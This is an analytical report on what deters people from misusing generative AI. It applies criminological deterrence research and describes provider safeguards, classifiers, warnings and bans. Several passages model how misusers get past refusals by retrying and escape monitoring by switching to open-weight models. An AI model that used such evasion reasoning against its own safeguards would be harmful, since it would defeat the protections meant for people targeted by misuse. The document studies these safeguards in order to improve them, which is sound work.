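# Does Fear of Being Caught Reduce Misuse of Generative AI?

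## How detection risk, effort and capability can each hold back misuse

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. The law and the rules of the companies that run it forbid some uses, including fraud, covert propaganda and fake sexual pictures of real people. A misuser is anyone who uses a generative tool for a forbidden purpose, or tries to. Some people are deterred, meaning that they refrain from an act at least partly for fear of a penalty. Others give up because of friction, which is the time, money, effort and inconvenience that an act involves even if nobody is caught. Still others reach a capability limit, a bound on what they can achieve with the tool because it is weak, it refuses or they lack skill.

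AI providers, the companies that run models for the public, benefit from knowing whether detection risk, effort or capability limits misuse most, because monitoring users, adding obstacles and training models to refuse take different kinds of work and burden honest customers differently. Few researchers have tested deterrence directly on people who misuse AI. Most of the evidence comes from street crime, traffic and tax offences, and older kinds of cybercrime, and it applies to AI misuse only to the extent that those offenders make similar choices.

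Suppose a man is thinking of turning a colleague's holiday photograph into a sexual deepfake, an AI-generated image or video that falsely shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. He might stop because he expects her to find out and go to the police. He might stop because creating an account and paying by card is too much effort late at night. Or the tool might refuse his request or produce an unconvincing image.

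Flynn, Powell and colleagues, in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, interviewed ten Australian adults in June 2024 who had committed this kind of abuse. One had searched Google, found a website and put the picture in. Another called it "quite a simple task" and was surprised, even a little scared, at how easy it was. None of the ten reported any legal sanction. Three of the fifteen victims in the same study had tried to report to the police, who took no action. Detection risk, effort and capability were therefore not strong barriers for these ten. But the sample includes only people whom nothing stopped, so it would miss someone who gave up at the payment page.

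### A model of the choice

The idea that would-be offenders weigh gain against punishment dates back at least to 1781, when the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that a punishment must at least outweigh the profit of the offence. Entorf (2012), in *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence*, compares that rule with a modern version, in which an offence is worthwhile if its benefit exceeds the probability of punishment times its severity. His example is a driver who owes 3 euros for parking and risks a 20-euro fine. If wardens catch one unpaid stay in ten, the expected fine is 2 euros, which is less than the fee, so a driver who cares only about averages won't pay for parking.

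The economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968, gave the idea its standard form. In Becker's theory, a person commits an offence if its expected utility, roughly the satisfaction he can expect from it, exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources elsewhere. Offenders have the same basic motivation as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Becker also denied that the theory requires people to have perfect knowledge or calculate very quickly.

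To cover a generative tool, the formula needs a place for effort and for the chance that the tool fails:

net value = qB − F − pS

Here q is the chance that the tool delivers what the person wants, B is the benefit if it does, and F is the friction. The perceived detection risk, p, is the person's own estimate of the chance of being identified, and S is the penalty they expect if that happens. The figures below are invented, in arbitrary units, only to show how the terms interact.

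| Situation | Calculation | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 × 100 − 10 − 0.05 × 200 | 40 |
| Perceived detection risk doubles | 0.6 × 100 − 10 − 0.10 × 200 | 30 |
| Chance of success halves | 0.3 × 100 − 10 − 0.05 × 200 | 10 |
| Detection is certain, but the only penalty is a ban that costs 20 to get round | 0.6 × 100 − 10 − 1 × 20 | 30 |

The perceived risk of being caught would have to rise fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.25, before the act stopped being profitable. If the only penalty is a ban and replacing the account costs 20, even certain detection would not make the act unprofitable.

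The table's result depends on its starting values, so it doesn't prove that blocking works better than watching. Halving q always takes away half of qB, which is 30 here. Doubling p takes away pS, which is only 10 because the man began by thinking detection very unlikely. If he had begun at p = 0.2, doubling it would have taken away 40. Doubling the perceived risk has the larger effect whenever pS is more than half of qB, and we would need evidence to know whether that is true of real misusers.

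The formula also oversimplifies in a way that matters for policy, because it treats certainty (how likely a penalty is) and severity (how heavy it is) as interchangeable. Doubling S in the first row has the same effect as doubling p. Certainty deters far more than severity, according to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the research arm of the US Department of Justice. Becker's explanation was that offenders like risk. Someone who likes risk loses more from a given percentage rise in the chance of conviction than from the same percentage rise in the punishment.

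Entorf's survey offers impatience as a different reason. Offenders seem to discount the future heavily, so a penalty at some unknown later date matters little to them. If so, deterrence also depends on swiftness, or how soon a penalty follows the act, which the formula leaves out. Courts are slow. Mamamia's *I was not yours to expose* (2026) reports that in Australia's first prosecution under its 2024 federal deepfake law, a student admitted creating or altering sexual material up to February 2025, and the court was still hearing sentencing submissions in September 2026.

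### Beliefs, penalties and partial restraint

Because p is a belief, it can differ widely from the true chance of being caught. Entorf describes how people who offend and get away with it lower their estimate of the risk, and some overrate their skill at avoiding capture. If a provider quietly doubles its detection rate, a misuser's p stays the same until he, or someone he hears about, loses an account. A stern warning with no detection behind it can raise p for a while, though probably not for someone who ignores it a few times and sees that nothing happens.

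The penalty S is also more than the maximum sentence set by law. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, Bailie (2026) compared these maximums for the Northern Ireland Assembly and found that they vary a good deal. Creating a sexual deepfake carries up to seven years in prison in South Korea, while publishing one carries up to two under US federal law. NIJ doubts that many offenders notice such differences, because they know little about the sanctions for particular crimes.

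People can feel shame even if they never face a court, but how much they feel depends partly on their friends. Several of the men Flynn and colleagues interviewed got laughter and admiration from theirs, which belongs under B, not S. Loss of access, the penalty that a provider controls, may badly hurt someone whose work depends on the account but barely affect someone with spare email addresses. Bans can also reduce misuse without making anyone afraid. Becker pointed out that prison cuts crime partly because prisoners cannot offend while inside, and a banned user who does not come back may be in the same position, so a fall in misuse after a wave of bans is not by itself evidence of deterrence.

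Fear of being caught can stop people from offending or only change how they do it. In general deterrence, a credible threat of punishment keeps potential offenders from committing the act. In restrictive deterrence, they still offend, but less often, on a smaller scale or more cautiously, to lower the risk. *Advancing restrictive deterrence* (Moeller, Copes and Hochstetler, 2016) also includes crimes that offenders shift to another time, place or tactic.

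One of the men in the Australian interviews put fake sexual images of his former partner on dating apps, but avoided source photographs "that could be traced to me". Fear of detection changed his method but left the victim no better off. Another man said he had been tempted to post on pornography sites to damage his former partner's career, but kept to WhatsApp groups instead, some with up to 50 members. He showed some restraint, but it is unclear from his remark whether fear had anything to do with it.

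### Who the misusers are

The terms of the formula vary widely from person to person. Many misusers act on impulse, out of curiosity, anger or a wish to amuse their friends. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reported a survey by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which 3.2% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. People who made them most often said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, while those who shared them most often said they did it for fun. If such people discount the future as heavily as Entorf suggests, ten minutes of hassle tonight could deter them more than a court date in two years.

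Bans may deter criminals out for profit less than they deter impulsive individuals. Claims Journal (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts behind a fake dating service that, by OpenAI's estimate, likely defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. An operation of that size can spread the money and effort it spends on new accounts or on getting round filters over all its victims, so it can treat a ban as an ordinary business expense. The two groups are not entirely separate, though, since 12% of the makers and 20% of the sharers in the Umbach survey gave financial gain as a reason.

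Fear of being caught probably deters state-backed teams least. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI had banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had been organizing a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister. Someone in that position has little reason to fear arrest at home and can share the effort with colleagues. The main constraints may be public exposure of the operation and the model's refusals and limited capabilities.

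### What a provider can do

Safeguards, a provider's mildest step, are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block forbidden requests. Provider monitoring backs them up. The company that runs the model reviews its use, through both automated checks and human reviewers, and can then warn users, ban them or refer them to the police.

*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses automated classifiers to check conversations as they happen. These classifiers can trigger extra instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a few cases, stop it from answering. The company also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

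A warning comes next. It does not suspend a ChatGPT user's account, but further violations can lead to restrictions or permanent loss of the account, according to OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account*. Suspensions and bans follow, and they are routine. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), and it notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Businesses that build their own products on Claude control some of these steps. In *API safeguards tools*, Anthropic advises them to consider requiring sign-up and giving each user an ID, and to warn, slow down or suspend repeat violators.

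Almost all of these measures affect more than one term. A refusal lowers q and raises F, since the man with the photograph must now reword his request or look for another tool. It may also raise p if he takes it as a sign that someone is watching. How much it lowers q depends on whether he can ask again. If retrying is easy, a capability limit only adds friction. Suppose that refusals have cut q to 0.3 and that a second, independent try adds 10 to F. Over two tries, his chance of success is 0.51, his average friction is 17, and the net value is 24 instead of 10, unless asking twice makes him feel watched.

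Lawmakers can also raise the effort that misuse takes and limit people's capability to do it. The Home Office guidance *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) prepares British police for new offences covering tools that make fake intimate images.

Offenders may respond to any of these barriers by displacement, which means moving to another tool, place, method or target after one has been closed or made risky. In Becker's account, the offender compares the act with his next best option, which may be the same act by other means. One alternative is an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without its maker seeing how it is used. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, most of them on the model-sharing site Civitai. Together they had been downloaded just under 15 million times.

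Suppose that running a downloaded model at home raises the man's friction to 30 and cuts his perceived detection risk to 0.01, for a net value of 28. If the provider doubles the perceived risk on its own service, the service is still worth 30 to him, so he stays. If it instead halves his chance of success, the service is worth only 10, so he switches to the downloaded model. The provider has then cut the value of its service to him by 30, but he has lost only 12 of his original 40 because he could switch.

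### What different studies can separate

Interviews with offenders reveal their reasons and tactics, including the restrictive deterrence that statistics tend to miss, but they leave out everyone who was deterred from offending. Surveys can cover both groups and measure perceived risk, but people who have offended and got away with it will report a low risk as a result of their offending, which makes cause hard to tell from effect. An experiment with invented scenarios avoids this problem by assigning the stated risk, penalty and effort at random. This separates the effects of p, S and F, but the experiment measures only what people say they would do.

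Studies of police and courts deal with real offences, but they make it harder to separate the factors that prevent them. Entorf notes that early studies struggled because crime affects enforcement as well as the reverse, and that they ignored the offences prevented by locking people up. Sudden changes in the law or in police funding provide stronger evidence. Even then, the "certainty" of punishment combines the chances of detection, charge and conviction. In Germany, the share of suspects whom courts formally convicted fell from 64% in 1981 to 42% in 2008, which a study counting only solved cases would miss. Enforcement by an AI provider also involves several steps, since a classifier may flag a conversation and a reviewer may then let it pass.

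Online, researchers can set up a honeypot, a fake site or service used to observe or warn people who try to use it, and show a warning to a random subset of visitors. Any warning page also interrupts the visitor, so only a comparison with a neutral page of the same length can separate the effect of fear from that of the interruption. The effects of police seizures are harder to separate because they happen at about the same time. Taking down a booter, a website that sells attacks which flood a victim's internet connection (also called DDoS-for-hire), removes a tool, makes its customers search for another and frightens some of them.

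*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined sexual deepfakes on three websites after the US TAKE IT DOWN Act and the closure of the site MrDeepFakes. It used the volume of other content on the sites to estimate how much deepfake content would have been posted without these events. Deepfake output on all three sites stayed at or above the estimate, which suggests no net fall there. This result is consistent with the law deterring nobody, but also with it deterring some users who were then replaced by people from MrDeepFakes.

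AI providers' own records are the closest available data on people who might misuse generative AI. They can show what an account does after a refusal or a warning, and sometimes whether a banned user returns under another name. But providers can't see what users do with a rival's tool or a model on their own computer, so they can't tell whether someone who stops has given up or switched.

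## What surveys and police studies show about detection and punishment

Criminologists have measured deterrence in earnest since the 1960s, mostly among people who steal, assault, sell drugs, drive drunk or cheat on their taxes. None of the studies in this section involved generative AI. The best-known result of this research is that the certainty of being caught or punished deters more than the severity of the punishment. If that also holds for AI misusers, a provider would deter more misuse by catching a larger share of them than by pressing for heavier penalties. Even for ordinary crime, how well the result holds depends on which kinds of certainty and severity the researchers compared.

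### How the certainty claim took shape

The early studies compared American states. Crime was lower where more people went to prison per reported crime, but not consistently lower where prisoners served more time. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, point out that recording errors alone can make certainty of punishment look effective. Suppose two cities each have 1,000 burglaries a year and send 50 burglars to prison, but police in one record only 500 of the burglaries. That city appears to have half the crime and twice the chance of prison (10% instead of 5%), although burglars behave identically in both. The same error does not make longer prison stays look effective, because time served is not calculated from the crime count.

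In *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century* (1998), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the criminal justice system as a whole deters a great deal of crime. He thought this conclusion was of limited use because policymakers hardly ever choose between the present system and none. They need to know how much more crime one more officer or one more year in prison would deter. In his 2013 essay, which NIJ condensed into its five points, he concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime far more than punishment does.

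Nagin's 2017 review, *Deterrence*, narrows the claim to one step leading to a penalty, which is being caught. If police catch 20% of burglars and half of those go to prison, a burglar's chance of prison is 10%. Doubling either figure raises it to 20%, but almost all the evidence concerns the chance of being caught. Nagin therefore restates the principle to say that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of the legal consequences. He says the policing and survey research provides no evidence on policies that make prison more likely after an arrest.

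Being caught may deter people by itself, because someone who is arrested can lose social standing or the respect of family and friends, whatever the court later decides. This explanation assumes that other people find out about the arrest.

### What extra police do

Most support for the apprehension principle comes from studies of police on the street. *The Effect of Police on Crime* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2013) estimates from five decades of data on medium and large US cities that 10% more police means about 5% less crime, with each offence weighted by its cost to society.

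Such estimates are hard to get right because cities may hire officers in response to rising crime, and official counts of officers contain errors. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, addressed these problems in two ways, using data on 242 large US cities from 1981 to 2018. One method used federal hiring grants, which changed police numbers for reasons that had little to do with local crime trends. The other used a second, separately collected count of officers to correct errors in the first. Both methods produced similar estimates that each added officer prevented 0.06 to 0.1 homicides a year, or one homicide a year for every 10 to 17 officers added.

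Arrests for serious crimes also fell, which suggests that the extra officers reduced crime mainly by deterring it. If they had done so mainly by catching and locking up serious offenders, those arrests would probably have risen, at least at first. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each new officer also made 7 to 22 additional arrests for minor offences such as liquor violations and drug possession, and some of the people arrested might otherwise have committed more serious crimes.

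Where police patrol also affects crime. In hot spots policing, police concentrate on the few buildings, corners and street segments where much of a city's crime occurs. In *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, Braga and Weisburd (2020) pooled 53 studies and found 16% less crime at the treated places than at comparison places with ordinary policing. An older statistical measure, better suited to yes-or-no outcomes than to crime counts, had put the reduction at about 8%. An earlier version of the review also found somewhat smaller effects in randomized experiments than in other designs. Nagin reports that in the first of those experiments, Minneapolis police roughly doubled patrols at some hot spots, and crime calls there fell by 6% to 13%.

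Nagin distinguishes between officers catching people after a crime and preventing some crimes by being present, such as by standing on a corner. He calls the second role that of a sentinel and believes it produces most of the deterrence. Researchers who studied rapid response to emergency calls found that it didn't help catch offenders, perhaps because most people call well after the crime. Better detective work probably doesn't raise the risk of capture much either.

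The best evidence on the certainty of being caught concerns a watcher whom the offender can see beforehand, but it doesn't separate fear from other effects. A thief who spots a patrol car faces a high chance of arrest, but he also has to wait or walk somewhere else, which is friction. In some of the pooled programmes, police also tackled the conditions that made a place attractive to offenders, so the 16% reflects all of these effects combined.

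### When heavier penalties do matter

Penalties for most crimes rise sharply when a young person reaches the age at which adult courts take over, so if harsher penalties deter crime, offending should drop at that birthday. David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for such a drop in the records of about 64,000 young people in Florida and found almost none. Randi Hjalmarsson used an annual national survey of the same young American men. When the men reached the age for adult court in their state, they raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by an average of 5.2 percentage points, but Nagin reports no convincing sign that they offended less.

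Results from Italy point the other way. In the summer of 2006 the Italian parliament, facing overcrowded prisons, cut up to three years from most inmates' sentences, and almost 22,000 of them were released on 1 August. Anyone who committed another crime within five years would have to serve the cancelled months on top of the new sentence. Two men with the same original sentence could have 6 and 30 months left to serve because they had entered prison on different dates. The second man would then face two more years than the first for any new crime in that period.

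Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, used these chance differences in timing to estimate the effect of a longer threatened sentence. Each extra month lowered the chance of reoffending within about seven months by 0.16 percentage points, or 1.3% of the average rate of roughly 12%. If the effect is the same for every month, the man threatened with 30 months would be about 4 percentage points less likely to reoffend than the man threatened with 6. Young people responded much as older ones did. Only people with relatively long original sentences seemed not to respond.

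However, among men with equal original sentences, each extra month of threatened prison time also means one month less already served. If prison makes people more likely to reoffend, the man with 30 months left might behave better simply because he had served less time. Drago and colleagues set this possibility aside because Ilyana Kuziemko's earlier estimates, using data from the US state of Georgia, suggested that longer stays do not increase reoffending. For *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, Roodman (2017) later obtained Kuziemko's code and access to her data, and concluded that her comparisons could not cleanly separate the effect of prison time from that of parole. He also thinks that prison in the United States tends to increase later offending. Anyone who shares that view has reason to discount the Italian estimate, though probably not to zero.

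California's "three strikes" law carries a much harsher penalty, 25 years to life for a third conviction, but had a smaller effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two strikes than among people who had also been tried twice for serious crimes but were convicted of a lesser offense the second time. Roodman reran the analysis and got 15%, nearly all of it in drug crimes, and he worried that the two groups had differed from the start. Even on the original figures, Helland and Tabarrok estimated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

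Harsh penalties can also change how people offend. *Lethal effects of three strikes* (Marvell and Moody, 2001) compared crime trends across US states and linked three-strikes laws to 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. Marvell and Moody attribute the increase to a few criminals who feared a life sentence and killed victims and witnesses to avoid identification. States did not adopt the laws at random, so other changes in the 1990s may have contributed. If they are right, fear of being caught made these offenders more careful but also far more dangerous, a harmful effect related to restrictive deterrence.

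Most of these findings fit together if punishment has diminishing returns, as Nagin argues. Going from no prison to a few months may deter many people, while going from ten years to twenty deters hardly anyone. The threat in Italy was at most three extra years, and it did not deter the men who already had long sentences. It was also unusually vivid because each man knew how many extra months he faced and that they would apply. A general increase in maximum sentences does not give offenders that knowledge.

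Diminishing returns don't explain everything. Klepper and Nagin's *The Deterrent Effect of Perceived Certainty and Severity of Punishment Revisited* (1989) found that what happens after detection can matter a good deal. Mostly middle-aged administrators were given several stories about a plumber who breaks the tax rules. They estimated the chance that the authorities would notice and the chance that criminal prosecution would follow, then said what they would do in his place. Both chances mattered to their answers, and for most of them fear of prosecution appeared to be a powerful deterrent.

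The administrators were only predicting their own behaviour. They were also respectable people with careers, and a tax audit that ends in a bill is a private embarrassment compared with a criminal trial. The prospect of prosecution may deter them as the prospect of arrest deters a burglar. If so, the apprehension principle should be broadened to say that people are deterred by the step at which their lives visibly get worse, which comes later for a taxpayer than for a burglar.

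The effects of certainty and severity of punishment are also hard to compare because they are measured in different units. Drago and colleagues calculated that a 1% longer expected sentence reduces reoffending by about 0.74%, while the police estimate above is that 1% more officers reduces crime by about 0.5%. The larger figure for sentences is weak evidence that severity matters more, because released Italian prisoners are not the population of a US city and 1% more officers does not mean a 1% higher chance of capture. But the comparison shows how much the usual ranking of certainty above severity depends on the options governments have, which are mostly hiring more police and adding years to sentences that are already long.

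### What people believe about the risk

Policing can deter only people who notice it or hear of it. According to Nagin's 1998 review, most surveys find that people who think punishment is likely or severe report fewer crimes. Researchers began interviewing the same people repeatedly to tell whether fear of punishment restrains people or their past offending shapes their beliefs about punishment. Klepper and Nagin report that these studies generally found little effect from the certainty or severity of official punishment. Upbringing, moral beliefs and other people's reactions mattered more.

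Klepper and Nagin did not consider this conclusive, partly because beliefs about risk are unstable. Someone who thinks in January that shoplifting is dangerous may have changed his mind by the time he steals in October. The Dunedin study, which has followed about a thousand New Zealanders since their birth in 1972–73, also provides some evidence of a lasting link. Participants who saw a higher risk of detection at 18 reported less crime at 26, even after adjustment for self-control and social class.

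If people's beliefs about the risk of arrest and punishment guide their behaviour, raising the actual risk will deter crime only when those beliefs change with it. Pickett and Roche (2016), in *Arrested Development*, list several studies that tested whether beliefs follow the actual risk, including one by Gary Kleck and colleagues in 2005. None found any evidence that they do.

People seem to adjust their estimate of the risk of arrest based on their own experience. Lance Lochner used two general US surveys and found that people who committed a crime without getting caught lowered their estimate, while people who were arrested raised theirs, according to *Using Risk of Crime Detection to Study Change in Mechanisms of Decision* (2024) by Barnes, Moffitt and colleagues. Shamena Anwar and Thomas Loughran also found that an arrest raises the estimate. These findings are compatible with the failure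 to find a link between perceived and official risks, since a shoplifter knows whether he was caught but has probably never seen the arrest statistics for his county.

A simple model, with invented numbers, gives a feel for the process. Suppose a man believes that a thief gets caught 5 times in 10, and holds that belief about as firmly as if he had watched ten thefts himself. After some thefts of his own, his new estimate is:

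(5 + times caught) ÷ (10 + thefts)

If a thief starts out estimating his chance of arrest at 50%, and holds that estimate as firmly as if it rested on ten observations, five undetected thefts lower it to 5/15, or 33%. An arrest on the sixth raises it to 6/16, or about 38%, which reverses only about a quarter of the drop. If his initial estimate had been as firm as a hundred observations, the five undetected thefts would have lowered it only to 48%. Real people surely update less neatly than this, and an arrest may frighten someone more than the calculation implies.

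Learning of this kind may explain why crackdowns wear off. Nagin cites reviews by Lawrence Sherman and H. Laurence Ross, who found that police campaigns against drug dealing and drunk driving usually work at first, then begin to lose their effect while they are still running. Sherman attributes this to people discovering by trial and error that they had overestimated the risk. In Ross's studies of drunk-driving laws in several countries, well-publicized measures cut traffic deaths, but the effect mostly disappeared within a year.

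### Twenty years of answers in Dunedin

The Dunedin study has tracked how such beliefs develop for longer than any other study. Interviewers asked participants at ages 18, 21, 26 and 38 how many times they would get caught if they committed a given crime on ten different days. Barnes and colleagues analysed the answers of 985 people. At 18, they expected on average to get caught about half the time for shoplifting and 64% of the time for burglary. At 38, the figures were 62% and 65%. Across the four crimes covered in every interview (shoplifting, car theft, burglary and fraud), the average rose by only about 4 percentage points in 20 years.

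People who thought one crime risky also tended to think the others risky, which suggests they have a general sense of how likely wrongdoers are to get caught. Men's estimates of the chance of getting caught were about 11 points lower than women's. When participants came to believe they had more to lose with their friends, their estimates also rose somewhat. A conviction was associated with an increase of 3.2 points, which was in the expected direction but just short of the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance.

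The data don't fully support the inference by Barnes and colleagues that people form these beliefs by the end of adolescence and that attempts to change them in adults are unlikely to achieve much. The average was stable, but individuals' scores changed considerably. The correlation between scores at 18 and 38 was only 0.33, so the earlier score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the later one. Some of that change must be measurement error, because the scores are rough guesses on a ten-point scale. But the study followed people through their ordinary lives and did not test a policy. In a Dutch experiment described in the same paper, moped riders' perceived risk of punishment did respond when police set up more checkpoints and singled them out for document checks.

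Perhaps the two results differ because moped riders see enforcement firsthand at a checkpoint, whereas most people don't notice background changes in arrest rates.

### Whether speed helps

Entorf's impatient offenders, who care little about distant penalties, should respond better to fast ones. But theory alone can't establish that faster punishment deters more. Nagin points out that anyone would rather pay a fine later, but a person may sensibly prefer to serve a jail term sooner. Speed is also hard to measure, and researchers have studied it much less than certainty or severity.

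The best-known test is a Hawaii probation programme called HOPE. Probationers with drug problems who missed or failed a drug test received a quick and predictable penalty, such as a night in jail. Penalties under the usual system were slower and less consistent. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman compared 330 people in the programme with 163 on ordinary probation and found large differences after a year. Other researchers then ran randomized trials of the same idea elsewhere. The table gives the results as Roodman reports them.

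| Trial | Outcome | Ordinary probation | Swift, certain penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 12 months | Drug tests failed | 46% | 13% |
| Hawaii, 12 months | Appointments missed | 23% | 9% |
| Hawaii, 12 months | Probation revoked | 15% | 7% |
| Hawaii, 76 months | Several new arrests | 47% | 42% |
| Hawaii, 76 months | Returned to prison | 29% | 21% |
| Four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas (1,496 people) | Arrests per person | 0.83 | 0.70 |
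| Same four counties | Convictions per person | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| A city in Delaware (384 people) | Any arrest for a new crime | 56% | 53% |
| Same city | Probation revoked | 21% | 30% |

The biggest improvements in Hawaii were in drug tests and appointments, the behaviour that officers checked and punished directly. Effects on new crime were smaller. In the four-county trial, arrests fell somewhat but convictions did not. In Delaware, the small difference in arrests could easily be due to chance, and more people lost their probation. The replications give little reason to expect that faster punishment would greatly reduce crime. HOPE made penalties both more certain and faster, so even the Hawaiian results can't show how much speed contributed.

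A smaller experiment in New Jersey had a clearer result. David Weisburd and colleagues studied 198 probationers who had fallen behind on court-ordered payments although they appeared able to pay. Within six months, 13% of those on ordinary supervision had paid in full, compared with 39% of those who received a formal notice of violation, which carried a threat of jail. Adding community service or job training to the threat made no difference. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells". Nagin takes the name as a reminder that certain punishment deters only if it is unpleasant, though it can be short.

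In all these trials, the court knew the probationers' names and where to find them, which matters for online misuse.

### Carrying the results over to anonymous users

In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the whole Danish police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected, according to an account that Nagin cites. A passing police officer might see a robbery, but most AI misuse happens at a keyboard, out of sight of any patrol, and in this respect it is more like fraud. A provider that hires 10% more reviewers therefore shouldn't expect 5% less misuse, nor should it expect closer monitoring of its worst accounts to reduce misuse as much as hot-spot policing reduces crime. Reviewers whom users never notice are more like detectives than officers on patrol. A message on the screen before the act is more like a patrol, and researchers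 have tested such warnings on other online offenders.

Unlike police who catch a burglar, a provider that detects a forbidden request may not know who made it. It may have only an email address created that morning, and can close the account without learning the user's identity. The user then never faces the informal consequences that make arrest frightening, such as the reaction of an employer or spouse. Someone who uses a company account, or pays with a card in their own name, is more like the administrators in Klepper and Nagin's study, and might well fear a police referral as the administrators feared prosecution. None of these studies covers people whom the authorities can detect but cannot identify.

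People can also learn faster online. A burglar might need months to commit five burglaries, whereas a user can send fifty forbidden requests in an evening. If nothing happens to him that evening, the formula above lowers his estimate of the chance of being caught from 50% to 5/60, or about 8%. That estimate may be too low, since a ban or a visit from the police could still come weeks later, but by then he will have done what he wanted.

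We don't know how high his estimate of the chance of being caught would be at the start. The Dunedin participants put that chance at about 70% for fraud and 10% to 16% for using marijuana, so knowing that an act takes place in private doesn't tell us how risky people will think it is. They gave those answers in 2011 or earlier, before generative chatbots reached the public.

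## Studies of making offences harder to commit

Studies of police patrols can't separate the effect of friction from the effect of fearing arrest, because a patrol causes both. Changes that make an offence harder to commit without raising the chance of arrest allow a better test of friction. Researchers have studied how such changes affect car thieves, burglars, sellers of spam-advertised pills and websites that sell attacks. None of these studies covers people who misuse generative AI.

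Much of this research belongs to situational crime prevention, an approach that the criminologist Ronald Clarke and his colleagues began developing at the British Home Office in the 1970s. It tries to change the settings in which crimes happen rather than the offenders. In *Situational Crime Prevention*, Clarke (1997) defines it as lasting changes to the immediate environment, aimed at a very specific kind of crime, that make the crime more difficult, riskier, less rewarding or harder to excuse. He assumes that anyone might commit some crime in some circumstances, so he draws no sharp line between criminals and other people.

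Increasing effort, increasing risk and reducing reward are separate ways to discourage offences. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, a chart for police and businesses, lists steering locks under effort, neighbourhood watch under risk and unmarked bullion trucks under reward. In the formula for net value, more effort means a higher F or a lower q, more risk means a higher p, and less reward means a lower B.

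Situational prevention can work by raising the risk of being caught, so its success isn't automatically evidence that making offences harder to commit reduces them. Obscene phone calls in New Jersey seem to have dropped substantially after the phone company introduced Caller-ID, which shows who is calling. Dialling was as easy as before, but callers had lost their anonymity, so the drop looks like deterrence.

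Helmet laws are harder to classify. *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?* (Clarke, 2012) reports that motorcycle thefts in Germany fell by almost two-thirds, from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986, as the authorities gradually enforced a law requiring riders to wear helmets. Many thefts were unplanned, and a thief without a helmet now stood out in traffic. He could avoid this by bringing a helmet, but that meant planning ahead. The drop could therefore reflect fear of being caught, the extra effort, or both.

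### Removing the means

Suicide is the clearest case for separating the effect of making an act harder from the effect of fear, because punishment is hardly a consideration. In 1958, domestic gas accounted for half of all suicides in England and Wales (2,637 of 5,298). To save money, the gas industry then began making gas from oil instead of coal, and later switched to natural gas. These changes eliminated the carbon monoxide in domestic gas. By 1977, suicides by gas had fallen to 8 and total suicides to 3,944.

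Clarke says there was little displacement to other methods, but his yearly figures suggest there may have been more. Between 1963 and 1977, suicides by other methods rose by about a quarter as much as gas suicides fell. Counting from 1958, they rose by nearly half as much. Some of that rise probably had other causes, because suicides by other methods were already increasing in the early years, when gas suicides had barely begun to fall. Even if that whole rise was displacement, about half of the reduction remained. People in despair differ from offenders, but their case shows that removing an easy means can prevent even a very strongly motivated act.

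### Car immobilisers

An electronic immobiliser stops an engine from starting unless it receives the right code, usually from a chip in the key. It does not identify the thief. General Motors began fitting immobilisers to its most frequently stolen American models in 1986. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) compared those models with similar American cars without immobilisers.

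| Thefts of new cars per 1,000 produced | 1983–88 | 1992–95 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that received immobilisers | 9.53 | 2.09 | −78% |
| Similar models without them | 4.46 | 4.30 | −4% |

Farrell's history also covers a measure that relied mainly on detection. A 1984 federal law required manufacturers to stamp identifying numbers on 14 parts of the car models that thieves liked most, so that police could trace stolen parts and professional thieves would be afraid to sell them. Federal evaluators found that new cars with marked parts had theft rates up to 20% lower than expected, but the effect seemed to vanish by the time the cars were two years old. The evaluators suspected that thieves had learned to remove the numbers.

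This is about the most direct comparison in car crime between making theft harder and making thieves fear being caught, and the first worked far better. But the comparison was unfair to the second, because marked parts could not deter joyriders, who abandon cars rather than sell their parts, and many police officers and repair shops knew little about the markings. A detection measure that offenders expected to lead to arrests might have done much better.

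Farrell also concludes that immobilisers caused the whole 80% fall in American car theft between 1990 and 2020. That is harder to accept because, in an earlier study he cites by Shuryo Fujita and Michael Maxfield, the theft rate fell by 49% between 1990 and 2007 while the number of cars without immobilisers fell by only 19%. If the device cuts theft by 78%, it could explain the whole 49% fall only if the cars that had it would otherwise have been stolen at more than three times the average rate. Farrell answers that manufacturers protected the most attractive targets first, which is true of General Motors and may be enough to explain the difference, though the comparison between models doesn't depend on it.

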